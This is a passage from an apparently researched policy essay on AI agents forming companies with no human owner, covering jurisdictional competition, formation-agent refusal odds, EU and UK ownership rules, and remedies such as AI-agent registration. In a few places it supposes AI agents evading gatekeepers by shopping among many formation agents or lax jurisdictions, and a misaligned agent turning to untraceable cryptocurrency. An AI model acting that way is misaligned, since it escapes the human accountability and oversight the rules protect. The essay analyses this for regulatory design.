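It is less clear whom the financial intelligence unit should then tell. Its usual partners are police and prosecutors, who look for a suspect. The company that developed the AI agent might be able to examine the agent's logs or shut it down, but the formation agent cannot tell the developer about the report, because the EU's ban on tipping off has no exception for developers. The unit would have to contact the developer itself, if it recognised the need to and could work out who the developer was.

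## Whether strict rules in one country matter when another has none

A formation agent in the EU will have to refuse a client with no human owner, but that client can immediately send the same request to an American agent. If an American company is as useful to the client as a European one, the refusal does little more than shift the fee to the American agent.

### Why the weakest country might decide

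Whether one country's strict rules matter when another has none depends on how countries treat companies formed elsewhere. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) describes a system in which a company can register anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. American states generally require a company from another state or country only to identify itself, name someone local to accept legal papers, and pay a fee.

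European law protects the freedom to form a company in one member state and do business in another. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital rule.

California, Japan and India apply some of their own company law to foreign companies that are really based there. LoPucki thinks this would barely hinder an AI-run company. Such rules cover matters like shareholders' meetings, while the law of the place of registration still determines which owners a company must disclose. A company can also move its registration to another country later, for example by merging into a company registered there. Of eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki examined, six allowed at least one way for companies to move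 in and out, while China and Japan allowed none.

### Asking twenty formation agents

If each formation agent independently refuses a bad client 90% of the time, a client who asks 20 agents has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding one who accepts. If agents refuse 99% of the time, the chance is about 18% with 20 requests but 63% with 100, and an AI agent can write 100 emails almost as easily as one.

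The refusal rate of 0.9 is close to the international result of the email experiment. The assumption that agents decide independently is doubtful, because all 20 see the same client and will probably notice the same flaws. Suppose half of all bad clients have a flaw that every agent spots, such as a crude forgery, and the other half face a refusal rate of 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but only about 49% of bad clients succeed within 20 requests, because the first half never do. Where agents insist on a live call, a client with no human owner may well be one that every agent refuses.

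Agents in the same country also follow the same law and often have the same supervisor, so careless firms cluster by country, as they did in the email experiment. Clustering makes it much harder for a client to get round refusals within a strict country, but those refusals matter less if the client is willing to buy abroad. Refusals don't alert other firms either, because a firm that reports a client generally can't tell the next firm about it.

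### States that compete for filings

LoPucki argues that places with lax rules will keep them. American states earn fees by registering companies, and founders can choose any state. If companies prefer fewer restrictions, the state with the fewest attracts the most business. A legislature that shut out AI-run companies would lose fees, and most founders who wanted one would register it elsewhere. Other scholars admire this competition, including Yale law professor Roberta Romano, who called it the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors.

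To test how much information Delaware required, LoPucki filed a 2016 annual report for BA 230 Corporation, a company without directors. The online form accepted the report with no director's name. Delaware took the payment, and in August 2017 its website still listed the company as in good standing.

Events since then fit the theory only in part. LoPucki thought a federal ownership law was not a viable reform, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act within three years. The Treasury later exempted 99.98% of the entities that Congress had meant to cover, according to FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*. The exemption is consistent with LoPucki's doubts about federal reform, but competition between states does not readily explain it, because a federal department granted it and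 a federal rule would have bound every state alike.

Other places have become stricter despite the competition. Britain now checks the identity of directors, and offshore centres that depend partly on company fees had the most careful formation agents in the email tests. Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies is meant to attract new business, as LoPucki would expect, but would also put that business under supervision. Competition encourages lax rules, but a government with a strong enough reason can resist it.

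### What a company needs after it exists

A company registered in a country with lax rules may still need a bank account to pay suppliers, as well as an office and customers, and some of these will be in countries with stricter rules. In Sharman's first study, far fewer approaches led to a bank account than to a company.

LoPucki recounts that Sharman bought a Nevada company with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. One of the five largest American banks opened an online account for the company after seeing only a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. American banks have had to identify the owners of new business customers since 2018, so such an account should now be harder to open.

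Landlords and ordinary customers are weaker barriers, because most have no legal duty to ask who owns a company. They may be satisfied with a registration number and prompt payment. A company that sells software and is paid in cryptocurrency may not need a bank or a building, and an AI agent could run this kind of company most easily. Strict rules in one country therefore matter most for companies that want property or ordinary money.

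### Europe's rule for foreign companies

The EU is about to put some of these barriers into law. Under Article 67 of the new Regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, a company formed outside the Union will have to enter its beneficial owners in a member state's central register before it

- buys real estate there;
- buys a car from a dealer for private use for at least €250,000, or a boat or aircraft for at least €7.5 million;
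- signs a public contract;
- begins a business relationship with a bank, law firm, formation agent or other business that the Regulation covers.

The last of these applies only if an official risk assessment rates the European business, or the foreign company's type or sector, as medium-high or high risk. Where it applies, the bank or professional must see proof of registration before going ahead. The rules start on 10 July 2027, and foreign companies that have bought property since the beginning of 2014 and still own it have until 10 January 2028 to register. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that legislators wanted foreign companies to be as transparent as European ones without discouraging investment.

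An American company that buys a flat in Lisbon will have to give a Portuguese register information that no American registry collects. Moving its registration from Delaware to Nevada won't remove this duty, because the duty depends on where the company does business.

The rule has limits. A company could truthfully register a front person, because that person is legally an owner. Article 67 requires the owners' details but doesn't mention the statement that a European company must give when it has no owner, so it is less clear what a company without one would file. The rule doesn't apply to a company that does no business in Europe.

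### FATF's hold on small states and large ones

Outside pressure can also change the lax country's own law. FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, works largely through banks, which adjust how they treat a listed country's money. The FACT Coalition calls these banks "unofficial market enforcers" of FATF's findings.

Monaco had been on the FATF grey list since June 2024. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported in mid-October that FATF considered Monaco's action plan substantially complete. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that all four countries came off the list on 30 October. FATF put Vietnam on notice the same day for reforming too slowly, so governments respond to listing at different speeds.

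The United States is harder to pressure. It helped to found FATF and issues the currency used for much of the world's trade, so few foreign banks could realistically treat its payments as suspect. Early in 2026, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether FATF would ever grey-list the country, and whether the US government would answer criticism with "reform or bluster". December's evaluation led to closer monitoring rather than grey-listing. FATF therefore has the least leverage over the country that LoPucki calls the largest supplier of anonymous companies.

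### Four remedies and three clients

Governments that don't want to wait for the United States to act can add checks elsewhere, and Congress could still impose anti-money-laundering duties on some US gatekeepers. Four remedies would affect the three clients differently.

| Remedy | Delegating owner | Front person | No human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at the British register | Passes in minutes | Passes, but leaves a verified name | Gets no company unless it recruits a person or passes off a fake |
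| Duties for American formation agents only | Passes after a call | Fails only if the questions go beyond identity | A careful agent refuses it |
| Duty to disclose an AI agent | Discloses it and confirms her instructions | Probably keeps quiet | Probably keeps quiet |
| Registration of AI agents | Registers as the responsible person | Can register, but becomes liable for the agent | Has nobody to register |

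Companies House, Britain's company registry, made identity checks compulsory on 18 November 2025 under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Directors must now verify their identity before their company can be formed. People with significant control, Britain's rough equivalent of beneficial owners, must do so within 14 days of the company's formation. Existing companies had a year to start complying.

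After that year, about 90% of live companies had complied and the registry had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). More exactly, 88.1% had complied as of 11 November, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026).

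This is a small burden for honest founders. The online check is free, and the government's app takes 2.4 minutes on average, according to Caithness Business' *Companies House confirms identity verification rollout from 18 November 2025*. People who are less confident online may be able to use a Post Office. An authorised accountant or formation agent can also verify a client, and is then legally responsible for the result. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* notes that this check has a different standard from client due diligence, so a small firm may have to check the same client under two sets of rules.

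Penalties have been light so far. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs. These were the first convictions the Insolvency Service had obtained, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of the directors had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. Fines of this size wouldn't worry a launderer. The stronger sanction is that an unverified founder cannot form a company.

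The high completion rate mostly shows that honest directors obey an easy rule. Companies House also reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, but many may be old typing errors, and it doesn't say how many false owners it found. LoPucki wrote that governments would have to check owners' identity documents and then judge whether each claim of ownership was plausible. Britain has started checking identities, but a front person would pass that check and fail only the plausibility check. Any client can also still buy an American company instead.

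An American law that covered only formation agents would avoid the bar's strongest objections, because formation agents have no attorney-client privilege to protect. Senator Carl Levin's bills on company ownership, first introduced in 2008, came close to this. They would have required formation agents to run anti-money-laundering programmes but exempted law firms that used a paid formation agent. The later ENABLERS Act would also have covered lawyers when they formed companies.

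LoPucki objects that applying the duty to these businesses would achieve little, since they are "merely a convenience" and founders can file directly with the state. This objection is good for human founders but weaker for an AI agent, because nearly every state requires a company to have a registered agent with a physical address in that state. If the duty also covered businesses that sell this service, as FATF's list does, an AI agent that filed its own papers would still need one of those businesses or a person willing to provide an address.

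Lawyers are the larger gap, since they could still sell the same company without asking any questions. An identity check alone doesn't have to cost customers much, since Naive's $249 package already includes one. Asking what the company is for costs more because somebody has to read the answer, but the front person would probably pass any cheaper check.

The third remedy would require clients or developers to disclose that an AI agent is giving the instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes proposals, surveyed by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, for identifiers that show when an AI agent took part in an activity. A related rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, already requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *AI Identity* (2026) found no federal law on AI identity in the United States.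 It also warns that national rules conflict, so an agent that meets Europe's transparency requirements may break China's labelling rules.

The furniture designer would only have to add a line to her first email, but a firm might turn away anyone who mentions AI instead of calling them. This is plausible because refusals rose between the two rounds of the email experiment.

The main objection is that the other two clients have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the duty would mostly identify the client who needs the least attention. Prosecutors might still be able to use it to charge a front person who lied, without proving where the money came from. A duty on developers could do more than a duty on clients, because if the common AI agents identified themselves regardless of what their users wanted, a front person would have to find one that didn't.

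**Registration of AI agents.** The most ambitious remedy would register each AI agent to a person or entity. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests requiring this of any agent that enters into a contract, and making the registered person or entity accountable for everything the agent does. Werbach proposes three levels of registration, from a simple identifier to a full version that requires somebody to post a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims.

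*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring anyone who deals with an AI agent to check its registration, much as an employer must check that a new employee may work in the country. Regulators could then cut off an agent's business by revoking its registration. Hadfield proposes the same system for advanced AI models, and notes that foreign developers would have to register to reach the market. As with Article 67, where the agent or its company was created would matter less than whom the agent wanted to deal with.

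Under such a rule, a formation agent could turn away an unregistered AI agent without judging its emails. A front person could register it, but would then be liable for its conduct, whereas shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. Few people who understood this liability would accept it for a small fee. The designer would bear the same liability, including for the forty deposits in the earlier example.

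Registration also threatens privacy. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an identifier that works like a number plate. It reveals nothing about the owner by itself, but a registry can trace it to the owner if the agent causes harm. They would require more information for risky acts such as opening a bank account. Their examples don't include forming a company, though it would be a natural addition.

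Their scheme could start without new legislation, but it is much easier to avoid because each business can ignore the identifier. Hadfield's own article argued that private registers can manage relations only among their members, so protecting outsiders requires a public register. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose registered companies that humans own and AIs run, and also expect voluntary adoption to fall short.

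AI agents are also hard to register, because a user can copy one, split it into versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues warn that if agents can't use ordinary payment systems, some may turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody has to identify them. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it. That could restrain an agent even in a country with no gatekeeper rules, but only if the training held, and a misaligned agent's training has already failed in some respect.
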